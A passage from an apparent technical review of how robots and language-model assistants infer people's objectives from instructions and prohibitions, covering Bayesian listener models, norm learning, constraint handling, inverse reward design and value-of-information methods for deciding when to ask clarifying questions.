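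Ghose and colleagues also ran a version in which the robot knew all 30 dishes in advance. Without asking questions, it took 1.9 unnecessary steps instead of 4.9. A fixed list is better when it contains the right answer, as it does when the robot cooks from a known menu.

### Expressiveness, cost and inspection

Here is how the four representations handle the household instruction.

| | "Mop, then bring coffee" | "Until it is dry" | Cost of inference | Checking the result |
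|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Needs a record of the mopping | Needs a feature for wetness | Simple arithmetic after two calls to a language model | A few weights are easy to read, but their effect on behaviour may not be |
| Temporal logic | Yes | Yes, once "it" has a fixed meaning | 10 to 90 minutes in Shah and colleagues' tests | Read one condition at a time |
| Programs | Yes | Yes, including how drying works | Repeated simulation of 20 candidates | Read the code or run it |
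| Sentences | Yes | Yes, with the ambiguity intact | A language model call for each goal, and more for planning | Easy to read, but hard to test a plan against |

The times are not directly comparable because the tasks and computers differed. Using sentences is not necessarily faster, though. In real-world trials, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step, even though it looked only two steps ahead.

The table also leaves out how the representations handle conflicts. A robot that touches the wet rug with one wheel fails a formula just as completely as one that never leaves its cupboard. Weights and programs can score the two differently, but the scores also allow trade-offs that the person may not want. In the program above, delivering coffee adds 10 and a step on the wet rug subtracts 5, so the robot will take one step on the rug if it can't deliver the coffee any other way. In temporal logic,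 adding a condition never weakens the others, which makes formulas a natural choice for rules that people expect a robot to follow whatever its task.

Representing objectives as sentences shifts the difficulty from inferring the objective to acting on it. GOOD's list of goals can include "Keep off the rug until it is dry", but the robot must still decide whether "it" means the rug or the floor before moving. A language model will make that decision while planning, perhaps differently each time, and the robot's probabilities won't include it. With a formula or a program, the two readings are separate hypotheses, so the robot can detect its uncertainty and ask which one the person meant.

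## Prohibitions and rules stated in language

A robot can apply Bayes' rule to both an order, such as "Bring coffee", and a prohibition, such as "Keep off the rug". A prohibition usually gives the robot less information about what to do now, because it rules out one thing and leaves the rest open. It also raises questions that an order doesn't, such as whether anything can outweigh it and what it implies about everything the speaker didn't mention.

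### Three routes to a house

A delivery robot can reach a house over shallow water, through mud or along a road. One route is worth 1 to the person it works for and the other two are worth 0. The robot's prior gives each route an equal chance of being the good one. The robot assumes β = 2 and, as in the reward-rational choice model, treats a sentence as a uniform distribution over the routes that fit it.

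If the person chooses among three positive orders, "Take the road" is worth 1 to someone who wants the road and 0 to anyone else. If the person chooses among three negative orders, "Not over the water" is worth 0.5 to someone who wants the road or the mud, because the robot might pick the other one, and 0 to someone who wants the water. The posteriors are as follows.

| Order | Road is best | Mud is best | Water is best |
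|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the road" | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| "Not over the water" | 42% | 42% | 16% |

The gap widens as routes are added. With ten routes, "Take the road" raises the probability that the road is best from 10% to 45%, while "Not over the water" lowers the water's probability only from 10% to 8%. Ruling out one route in ten hardly helps the speaker, so in this model people with different favourites are about equally likely to give that instruction.

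This weakness matters most when the robot already favors one option. Suppose there are again three routes, and the robot assigns a 70% probability to the water being best and 15% to each of the others. After "Take the road", it puts 57% on the road and obeys. After "Not over the water", it still puts 46% on the water and 27% on each of the others, so it crosses the water. People often forbid something because the robot seems about to do it, so this case is not rare.

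### Why forbid when you could direct?

In this example, the listener learns nothing extra from the fact that the person said "Not over the water" when "Take the road" was available. With all six orders available, someone who wants the road says "Not over the water" 17% of the time instead of 42%, but the rates for the other two kinds of people fall in the same proportion, because everyone in the model has one favourite route and could have named it. The posterior therefore stays at 42%, 42% and 16%.

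The choice becomes informative once the robot considers people with no favourite. Suppose someone minds only the water and values the mud and the road at 1 each. With β = 2, this person says "Not over the water" 26% of the time, compared with 17% for someone who wants the road. With β = 5, the figures are 32% and 7%. If a careful speaker forbids one option and names no alternative, the most likely reason is that they don't mind which of the others the robot takes.

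The speaker may also be relying on the robot's habits. Suppose the speaker and the robot both know that the robot, left to itself, would take the water 90% of the time, the road 9% and the mud 1%. Forbidding the water then sends it along the road nine times out of ten, so the speaker can predict what it will do. If the robot takes this into account, with β = 2 and all six orders available, it now assigns the road a probability of 71% after the same order, "Not over the water", nearly as much as the 78% after "Take the road".

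The model leaves out other explanations. The person may know that the water is dangerous today but not which of the other routes is better. The speaker in these models always knows the reward. The person may also be thinking about later trips. In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom task, an instruction to pick a particular mushroom was useless in patches where it didn't grow. A prohibition doesn't have this problem, because a robot on a map with no water obeys "Not over the water" whatever it does.

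### Penalties and constraints

So far, the prohibition has been evidence about rewards, which the robot can trade off against each other, as when it stepped on the wet rug to deliver coffee. A constraint instead removes the forbidden action from the robot's options before it compares rewards, so no delivery is valuable enough to justify that action.

People use "don't" both for absolute rules and for penalties that other goals can outweigh. Someone who says "Don't walk on the flowerbeds" would probably want the robot to cross them to reach a child in the pond, but someone who says "Don't give anyone the door code" may want no exceptions. If the robot reads a prohibition as a penalty, it also has to guess the size of the penalty, because the wording gives little indication of it.

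Constraints cause a different problem for a robot that averages over its posterior. Suppose it represents a constraint as an infinite penalty and gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that it must never cross the water. One percent of an infinite penalty is still infinite, so the robot never crosses. A designer can avoid this by having the robot obey a constraint only when its probability passes some threshold. Uncertainty about the world can also stop the robot from moving. If every route carries a small risk of touching water, a strict constraint rules out all of them.

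Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, deal with this by setting a limit on violations. Their agent looks for the behaviour that solves

maximise expected reward, subject to expected violations ≤ h

where h comes from the sentence. They distinguish this from subtracting points for violations, and warn that large penalties can make training unstable or teach an agent not to move at all. The limit applies to the average over many runs, however. With h = 1, an agent may break the rule five times in one run if it keeps to it in four others.

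HazardWorld is a set of simulated worlds, built to test the approach, in which an agent collects objects while obeying a written constraint. Crowd workers wrote the constraints, including 984 for the gridworld version. Some set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance from a hazard or depend on past events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

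The agent, called POLCO, has two parts. One reads the sentence, marks the squares in view that are off limits and predicts the number of violations allowed. The other uses these marks to choose moves. Keeping the parts separate lets the agent apply its understanding of constraints to a new task. A key was worth 3 points in training but −3 in the test, where the constraints also used wording that the agent had not seen. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and reduced violations by a factor of 1.8. The reward figure is so high partly because the main alternative designed to obey constraints usually collected little reward.

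POLCO interprets a budget literally. One of the workers wrote that lava hurts a lot, but that special shoes allow up to five steps on it. Under the formula, the first five steps carry no penalty, so the agent will take all of them for even the smallest gain. The writer surely meant the agent to avoid lava unless crossing it was worthwhile, and expressing that would require both a penalty and a limit.

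POLCO's training also requires a correct record of which moves break which constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. One language model condenses the constraint, and another turns the condensed version and a description of the agent's situation into lists of numbers. If the two lists are similar enough, the system counts a violation. Similarity alone can't distinguish "Keep off the grass" from "Keep to the grass", so the method relies heavily on the first model to restate the sentence to say what is off limits.

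During training, Lou and colleagues' agent maximises reward minus α times the predicted violations. The training procedure adjusts α to control violations, so α can rise when breaking the rule earns more reward. If α were a fixed penalty, the higher reward would lead to more violations. Because α depends on the reward available, it is not an estimate of how much the person minds a violation.

### What a list of rules leaves unsaid

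No list of rules covers every case, and Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, studied how people fill the gaps. They found that people taught prohibitions infer that anything not forbidden is allowed, while people taught permissions infer that anything not permitted is forbidden. Philosophers call these two assumptions closure principles, because they settle the cases that the rules leave open.

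Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults and added a group of 40 who learned obligations. Participants read about a farm with four barns, one red, one blue, one yellow and one green. The mice's rule book has only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. Participants then judged, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn, must not visit it or has to visit it.

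| What the two rules say | Green barn is permissible | Green barn is forbidden | Green barn is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Nichols and Gaus had predicted that the first two rows would have opposite answers, by assuming that people expect a teacher to choose informative rules. For example, suppose the green barn is equally likely to be off limits or not, and a teacher who lists prohibitions mentions 90% of the barns that are off limits. If the green barn isn't on the list, the probability that it is off limits falls from 50% to 9%. If the teacher instead lists permissions, and is equally thorough, leaving out the green barn lowers the probability that it is allowed from 50% to 9%.

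The conclusion depends on how complete the list is. The book in the experiment has "only two rules", which encourages participants to treat the list as complete. Someone who tells a kitchen robot not to touch two things is probably naming what came to mind. If people mention 40% of what they want left alone, the probability that an unmentioned item is off limits falls only to 38%.

The result for obligations was less clear. On average, participants leaned towards saying that Marky may visit the green barn, but their ratings were not significantly above the midpoint of the scale. The ratings varied widely, which suggests that people disagreed about whether someone with a list of duties may also do things that aren't on it.

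Nichols and Gaus also found a bias towards liberty. Participants who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer that other actions were allowed, although less so if an action might do harm. A Bayesian learner can show the same caution about harmful actions because of its prior. If it starts out 90% sure that something dangerous is forbidden, and a list naming 90% of what is forbidden leaves that thing out, the probability falls only to 47%. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports that, until age five, children who learned prohibitions were more restrictive than adults about what else was allowed.

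### Learning rules from what people do

Most rules are unwritten. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), Tan Zhi-Xuan, who later led the work on CLIPS, and Desmond Ong study how people infer such rules from behaviour. Their example is someone carrying a tray across a cafeteria. The person may enjoy returning trays, or a rule may require it. Because a rule applies to everyone present, while a desire belongs to one person, a learner can combine evidence about the rule from several people.

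Tan and Ong's experiment used two scenes, one about returning a tray and one about dropping litter, in which one person may break a possible rule and an onlooker may then object. Some of the 200 participants estimated how likely people are to act in each way with and without the rule. Tan and Ong put these estimates into Bayes' theorem and compared the results with what other participants concluded after seeing the events. Participants became less confident that a rule existed when the first person left the tray behind, and more confident again when the onlooker asked that person to return it.

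The request is addressed to one person, but it is also evidence about everyone's obligations. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule exists, and onlookers speak up 10% of the time if it does and 2% of the time if it doesn't. One request raises the probability of a rule to 83%, while silence lowers it only to 48%.

Tan and Ong compared several versions of the model. The version in which rules affect both desires and actions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.94 in the tray scene and 0.93 in the litter scene. A version with desires but no rules did just as well in the tray scene, at 0.94, but dropped to 0.77 in the litter scene. The evidence for modelling rules separately therefore comes mainly from the litter scene, where a prohibition conflicts with what people would like to do.

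Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, extend the idea to a longer list of possible rules. Simulated agents live by a river, eat apples and sometimes have to clean the water. A prohibition specifies an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation specifies a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, if more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

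A newcomer watches the others and updates its belief in each possible rule v:

new P(v) ∝ P(actions | v) · old P(v)

The likelihood applies the Boltzmann formula to the long-run value of each action, with a penalty for breaking v. The newcomer also assumes that everyone else knows and follows the same rules, so it does not have to infer each agent's beliefs.

With 68 possible rules, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations, too many to check. Oldenburg and Tan therefore use a mean-field approximation, in which the newcomer updates the probability of each rule separately, as if it were the only rule that could be in force. The newcomer then follows any rule whose probability passes a threshold. Breaking a rule lowers the newcomer's utility by a finite amount, so these prohibitions are penalties in the sense used earlier, but rules below the threshold don't affect its behaviour.

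In the main test, three experienced agents followed five rules. The newcomer learned 83% of them on average within 300 steps, while earlier methods without an explicit model needed millions. But only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones.

Some of the imaginary rules came from coincidence. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer sometimes concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Others came from the approximation, which updates each rule separately. If the river is more than 40% dirty, it is also more than 30% dirty, so the same behaviour supports rules with either figure. In a full Bayesian calculation, once one rule explained the behaviour, that behaviour would be weaker evidence for the other.

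The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this duty a probability of only 40%, because it couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether the duty was hard to fulfil or didn't exist.

Prohibitions were also easier to pass on. As older agents died and new ones replaced them, the agents preserved a prohibition on eating too many apples even with lifespans of 50 steps, but gradually forgot their obligations even with lifespans of 600. Everyone obeys a prohibition all the time, while an obligation applies only to some agents and only now and then. A prohibition was weak evidence in the three-routes example because the robot wanted to know the best route, but here the learner wants to know the rule itself, and every agent that avoids the forbidden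 action adds evidence.

### Adding what people say

Oldenburg and Tan's agents learn only from behaviour. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could turn rules stated in words into probabilities, but they don't test this. Stated rules would help most where behaviour is ambiguous. If people are 20 times as likely to state a rule that exists as one that doesn't, hearing "Farmers must pay the cleaner" would raise the newcomer's belief in that rule from 40% to 93%. Being told "These five are all the rules" would also rule out the imaginary ones, because they aren't among the five.

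Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use only statements as evidence. They call these statements normative testimony, because a statement reports what the speaker wants without settling it completely. A user named Karli who says "Do not share my medical records" may still be happy for her mother to know about a prescription. Their program, SocialBot, uses logical rules instead of probabilities to work out what each user currently allows. Its designers choose the closure principle in advance, which determines whether an act is permitted or forbidden when no rule covers it. They recommend forbidding by default for private information and permitting by default for harmless acts such as walking.

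When the default is to forbid, a permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader prohibition. A later prohibition that is at least as broad cancels the permission. If a prohibition is narrower than a permission, or the two only partly overlap, the prohibition takes precedence wherever both apply, regardless of which came first. So if Karli says that her children must be told about her health and later says "Do not share my medical records", the program stops telling her children.

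SocialBot answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly. Olson and colleagues wrote both the dialogues and the correct answers, so the test shows that the program follows their logic, which may not match what users mean. In one dialogue, a user called Plato says "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates" and then "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because the two statements only partly overlap. But Plato may have added the second sentence to make an exception for juice. A Bayesian listener would estimate how likely Plato was to say it if he still wanted to keep his juice preferences from Socrates, and could be unsure enough to check with him.

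### The text of a rule and its purpose

Inferring an objective from a rule means looking for the rule's purpose, and lawyers have long disagreed about how much that purpose should count. In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that the text alone is enough to exclude an ordinary car. Fuller asked whether the rule would also exclude a working army truck that citizens wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial, and concluded that nobody can apply the rule without knowing what it is for.

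In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) put the question to people with and without legal training. In one study, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including one that banned shoes to keep a flat clean.

| Case | Example under the shoe rule | Judged to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Against both text and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
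| Against the text only | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Against the purpose only | Bare, muddy feet | 22% |
| Against neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

Both the rule's text and its purpose mattered, but the text mattered more, including to people with legal training. A robot that followed only the purpose would let in the new shoes and stop the muddy feet, and most people would disagree with how it applied the rule in both cases.

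Uncertainty about the purpose can't fully explain these results, though it would be a good reason to stick to the text. In another of the studies, participants read that a restaurant banned dogs to stop them from bothering customers. Even so, 90% said that a quiet dog in a handbag broke the rule, and 48% said the same of a guide dog. Struchiner and colleagues mention that following the text also lets people who disagree about values predict each other's behaviour, and prevents mistakes by people who would weigh the consequences badly. Both reasons apply to robots. For example, a household can plan around a robot that never comes in with its outdoor wheels on, even when they are clean.

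Participants judged whether someone broke the rule, not what that person should have done. People can agree that the guide dog breaks the rule and still want the restaurant to let it in. A robot needs to know both what the rule covers and when its owner would want an exception.

Language models weigh a rule's text and purpose much as people do. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave models both published cases and new ones written after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised answers to the new cases. Both text and purpose affected every model's judgments. People relied slightly less on the text in the new cases than in the published ones, and so did the models. In a second round with newer but small models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the models' judgments correlated with people's at 0.78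 or higher, with a median of 0.91. The models' answers varied less than people's, so a model's answers can match the human average but understate how much people disagree.

Extra thinking may affect people and models differently. In earlier research that Nunes and colleagues build on, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on a rule's text than people who had to answer within four seconds. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to the rule's purpose when they reasoned more.

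### When the "not" gets lost

All of these methods assume that the machine detects the negation, which many robots fail to do. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the task and left the excluded item alone. They also tested their own correction, NegaAlign.

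| Model | Ordinary instructions | Negated instructions | Negated instructions with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71% | 1% | 58% |
| π0 | 68% | 15% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 93% | 3% | 88% |

A robot that picked one of the three foods on the table at random would avoid the chips two times in three, so the failures can't come from ignoring the sentence altogether. The robots seem to act on the noun and miss the "except", and so treat a prohibition as an order to do the forbidden thing. Li and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists mostly of positive instructions.

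When a separate, small language model rewrote each negated instruction as a positive one, π0.5's success rose only to 56%, and its success on ordinary instructions fell to 72%. NegaAlign instead adds small layers inside the model and trains them so that the model processes "any food except the chips" as it would an instruction for one of the permitted foods. The training took under five hours for π0.5 and required no new demonstrations. On a physical robot arm, NegaAlign raised success on negated instructions from 12% to 89%. However, Li and colleagues trained the layers for a chosen set of negated instructions, so the results don't show that the robot would understand a new kind of prohibition.

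Language models can have similar trouble with text. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word, for example to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when its chance of giving the word without the prohibition was below 20%, and in 44% when that chance was at least 80%. Larger models may well do better, but as with the robot that was already 70% sure about the water, the prohibition was least effective when the model was most inclined to break it.

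In 27% of the prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the rule, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. Rana suggests phrasing such instructions without naming the word. The same approach might help with a robot, since "Stay on dry land" forbids the water without mentioning it and still lets the robot choose between the mud and the road.

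## Acting, hedging and asking when the objective is uncertain

After interpreting an instruction, a robot usually has probabilities over several objectives and must still choose an action. Suppose someone hands the delivery robot a parcel and says, "Get this there quickly." The route through the water is fastest, the mud is slower and the road is slowest. The person may care only about speed, may also want the parcel to stay dry, or may want a dry parcel and a clean robot at the door. The table gives the reward for each route under each objective, and the headings show the probability the robot assigns to each objective.

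| Route | Speed only (45%) | Speed, dry parcel (30%) | Speed, dry parcel, clean robot (25%) | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Mud | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

A robot that acts on the most probable objective crosses the water, one that maximises expected reward goes through the mud, and one that guards against the worst case takes the road.

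Acting on the most probable objective is the hardest of these to defend. The robot is 55% sure that the parcel should stay dry, but it soaks the parcel because that 55% is split between two objectives, each less probable than the one that favours soaking. Maximising expected reward avoids this and earns the most on average if the probabilities are right. The best robot in Milli and colleagues' supervision model acts on the posterior mean for the same reason.

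The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities. The robot would take the road even if there were only a 1% chance that the person wanted it to arrive clean. The designer therefore has to decide which objectives are plausible enough to count. If the robot ignored objectives less than 30% likely, the worst case for the mud would rise to 7, and the robot would go through the mud.

### What the author of a reward never considered

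Caution makes most sense when a robot meets something that its instructions weren't meant to cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise.

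Their robot treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence about the one she wanted. The likelihood is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · R)

where R is the true reward that a robot following the stated reward would earn in the situations Alice had in mind. Those situations contain no lava, so R is the same whether she hates lava or loves it. Her silence about lava therefore tells the robot nothing, and its beliefs about lava stay where they started.

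Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves 2 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to this unfamiliar ground being worth −10, 0 or 10. The expected reward of the shortcut is 2, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it, however widely the possible values are spread. A cautious robot that plans for the worst case goes around, because the shortcut could be worth −8.

The cautious robot would also go around a pot of gold if Alice had never thought about gold either, because the calculation is the same. She would then miss out on something she would have been delighted to have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to reducing it.

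The method was tested on simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The tests measured how often the robot entered a lava square. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through lava, while the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognise each type of ground. In another test, two sensors agreed on the designer's map, but on the test map lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

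In harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. The method still worked well when the stated reward was a weighted sum of them. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could head for lava that the classifier had mislabelled as the target. The cautious robot had to find weights on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, which made it harder to work out what the stated reward left uncertain.

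The worst-case rule also depends on where each reward function has its zero. In the parcel example, the robot could score each route by how much reward it loses compared with the best route for the same objective. The largest possible losses are then 7 for the water, 3 for the mud and 6 for the road, so the cautious robot switches from the road to the mud, though the person's preferences have not changed. Moving the zeros never affects the choice of a robot that maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour on the designer's map. They suspect that this worked because the test maps were so similar to the designer's.

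### Why some assistants never ask

The parcel robot could also ask the person what they want. Whether it does depends on how it plans, and one popular shortcut gives it no reason to. Working out how future evidence might change the robot's beliefs takes a great deal of computation. The QMDP approximation, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, avoids this by assuming that the robot will know everything from the next step onwards. The robot picks the action a with the highest

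Σ P(g) · Q(a, g)

where the sum runs over the possible goals and Q(a, g) is the long-run value of a for a robot that knows the goal is g. CLIPS, the assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, chooses its moves in this way, with costs in place of rewards.

If the parcel robot knew the objective, it would always take the best route and get an average reward of 7.6. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 1 and waiting a moment reduces it by 0.2. Under QMDP, asking is worth 6.6, waiting is worth 7.4 and setting off through the mud is worth 5.5. The robot waits because it expects to know the objective a moment later whether it asks or not. If the person says nothing more, the robot repeats the calculation and keeps waiting.

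A question helps the robot only by providing information, and QMDP assumes that the robot will get that information after any action. The robot will therefore never ask if another action has a smaller penalty and keeps its options open. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP never underestimates what the robot can achieve. Here it values waiting at 7.4, but waiting is worth at most 5.3 if the person stays silent.

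The assumption does less harm when people keep supplying evidence unprompted than when they give an order and leave the room. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) uses QMDP for a robot that helps the person steering it, since each movement of the controls reveals more about the goal and constant questions would be frustrating. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies tasks in which the assumption is exactly right, because each goal leads the person to a different first action.

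### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the amount by which its answer can be expected to improve the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write V(b) for the expected reward of the best action given beliefs b. The value of a question is then

Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is what the assistant would believe after hearing y. The assistant asks the most valuable question if it is worth more than it costs, and otherwise acts.

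Without asking, the parcel robot can expect 5.5 from the mud. Here is what two questions would add, if the person answers truthfully.

| Question | If yes | If no | Expected reward after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Must the parcel stay dry?" | Mud, worth 4.3 (55%) | Water, worth 10 (45%) | 6.85 | 1.35 |
| "Must I arrive clean?" | Road, worth 4 (25%) | Mud, worth 7 (75%) | 6.25 | 0.75 |

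If asking a question lowers the robot's reward by 1, the first question is worth asking, but the second is worth asking only if the person says that the parcel must stay dry. In that case the robot is unsure whether to choose the mud or the road, and the second question is worth 1.36. A robot that looks only one question ahead doesn't account for this possibility, so it values the first question at 1.35 instead of about 1.55.

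Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether the parcel is for the customer's brother or sister, who live at the same address. With even odds, asking would remove one bit of uncertainty, more than either question in the table, but the answer wouldn't change the route. A rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold ignores the stakes. If every reward in the first table were a tenth as large, the robot would be just as unsure, but the question about keeping the parcel dry would be worth only 0.135.

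### Language models that weigh the cost of asking

A language model can estimate all the numbers in this calculation. Dong and colleagues prompt a model for the probability of each thing the user might want, have it predict the answers to a question, and prompt it again for those probabilities given each answer. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In the games, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10.

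The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the comparisons used the alternatives' best settings. With Gemini on the games, it scored 5.01 when the penalty per question was 0.05, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But when the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An assistant that accurately estimates how much its questions will help shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model's estimates were probably too high.

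*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers cases where the user can correct a mistake afterwards. Acting then provides information too, so a question may not be worth the trouble. The paper's system, REVOIR, has a language model propose what the user might want, simulate the user's answers and corrections, and score the results. REVOIR asks only if asking scores higher than acting.

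In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Part of this lead came from examples of other users in its prompt. Without them, it satisfied 50–52%.

On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini was about as accurate when it asked questions to reduce uncertainty as when it used REVOIR, but it asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. In a test with a smaller model where users could correct its answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. More reasoning effort was not a substitute for REVOIR. It generally led GPT-5.4-mini and other small models to ask fewer questions, apparently because they spent the extra effort on composing an answer.

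### Training and prompting models to ask

Information gain can still be useful for training, when the right goal is known. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. Its reward for a question is

(1/L) · [ln P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − ln P(goal | conversation)]

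where L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Saying nothing earns 0, so the model has a reason to keep quiet when an answer would only distract it. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, because a more generous one would have rewarded vague questions too.

Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% by asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model several times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate to 23.0%. But the potential gain from clarification was limited. One of the agents succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and in only 18% when the user's intentions were fully stated, so most of its failures had other causes.

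*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) changes only the agent's prompt. An agent may lack confidence because a task is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore prompts the agent to report two numbers, its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request, and to ask for clarification if the uncertainty is at least 0.5.

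Half the tasks in the tests had details missing. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of vague tasks in which it asked. On household tasks, the average F1 across five models was 0.68, compared with 0.39 when the agent reported a single confidence score. An agent that asked every time would score about 0.67, so the result is only slightly better than always asking. The agents correctly distinguished vague from complete requests 68% of the time on household tasks, but only 49% of the time on shopping tasks, which is no better than chance. Average task success across all the tests also fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, which Matsnev attributes to the extra instructions competing with the task for the model's attention.

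F1 also doesn't show whether an agent asked about the right thing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that can measure this. It sets up each decision as an optimisation problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

### Answers that make matters worse

An answer that takes no time or effort to get can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, because the decision-maker can ignore it. Language models don't always meet this standard. In Deng and colleagues' tests, success rose when models could ask a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased further.

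Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, found a similar problem when models had to uncover hidden goals. They removed some of the person's goals from the model's instructions in planning puzzles from five domains. They also gave the model the plan the person expected it to follow, which was based on the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. When told to name the person's goals, none of the models asked anything, though the prompt called for an answer and didn't suggest asking.

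Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models write questions, and another language model, which was given the true goals, answered them. On block-stacking puzzles, Gemma 4 26B identified the full set of goals 13% of the time without asking and 42% of the time with the answers. But on puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5 27B fell from 52% to 37%. The answers also made both models more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. Across the five domains, the share of Qwen's responses that included such goals rose from 11% to 36%.

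The simulated person caused part of the problem. It sometimes listed the hidden goals, but other times it made false statements or replied that there were no goals beyond those listed, although the models had never seen the full list. A Bayesian listener would assign a likelihood to each answer, as it does to each order, and could allow for the chance that the answer was wrong.

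## Explicit inference compared with end-to-end language models

A Bayesian listener can allow for wrong answers because its designer has specified how often people give them. A language model on its own has no such explicit assumption, but it has learned from far more conversation than any hand-built speaker model covers, and it can respond to sentences that no designer anticipated. Researchers have used language models in place of explicit inference, used them as one part of it, and trained them to imitate it.

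### One request, three designs

Suppose someone has wiped two picture frames on a shelf, where a dusty frame and a dusty lamp remain, and says to a household robot, "Hand me the dusty one." The person is probably cleaning the frames, but may be cleaning the whole shelf.

An end-to-end model maps the words and the scene directly to movements. The vision-language-action models that Li and colleagues tested on negated instructions work this way, and nothing in their training requires them to represent the person's goal separately. Any uncertainty appears only in the probabilities of the next movement, which combine uncertainty from different sources. A 60% chance of reaching for the frame could reflect uncertainty about what the person is doing or about which object is the frame and which is the lamp.

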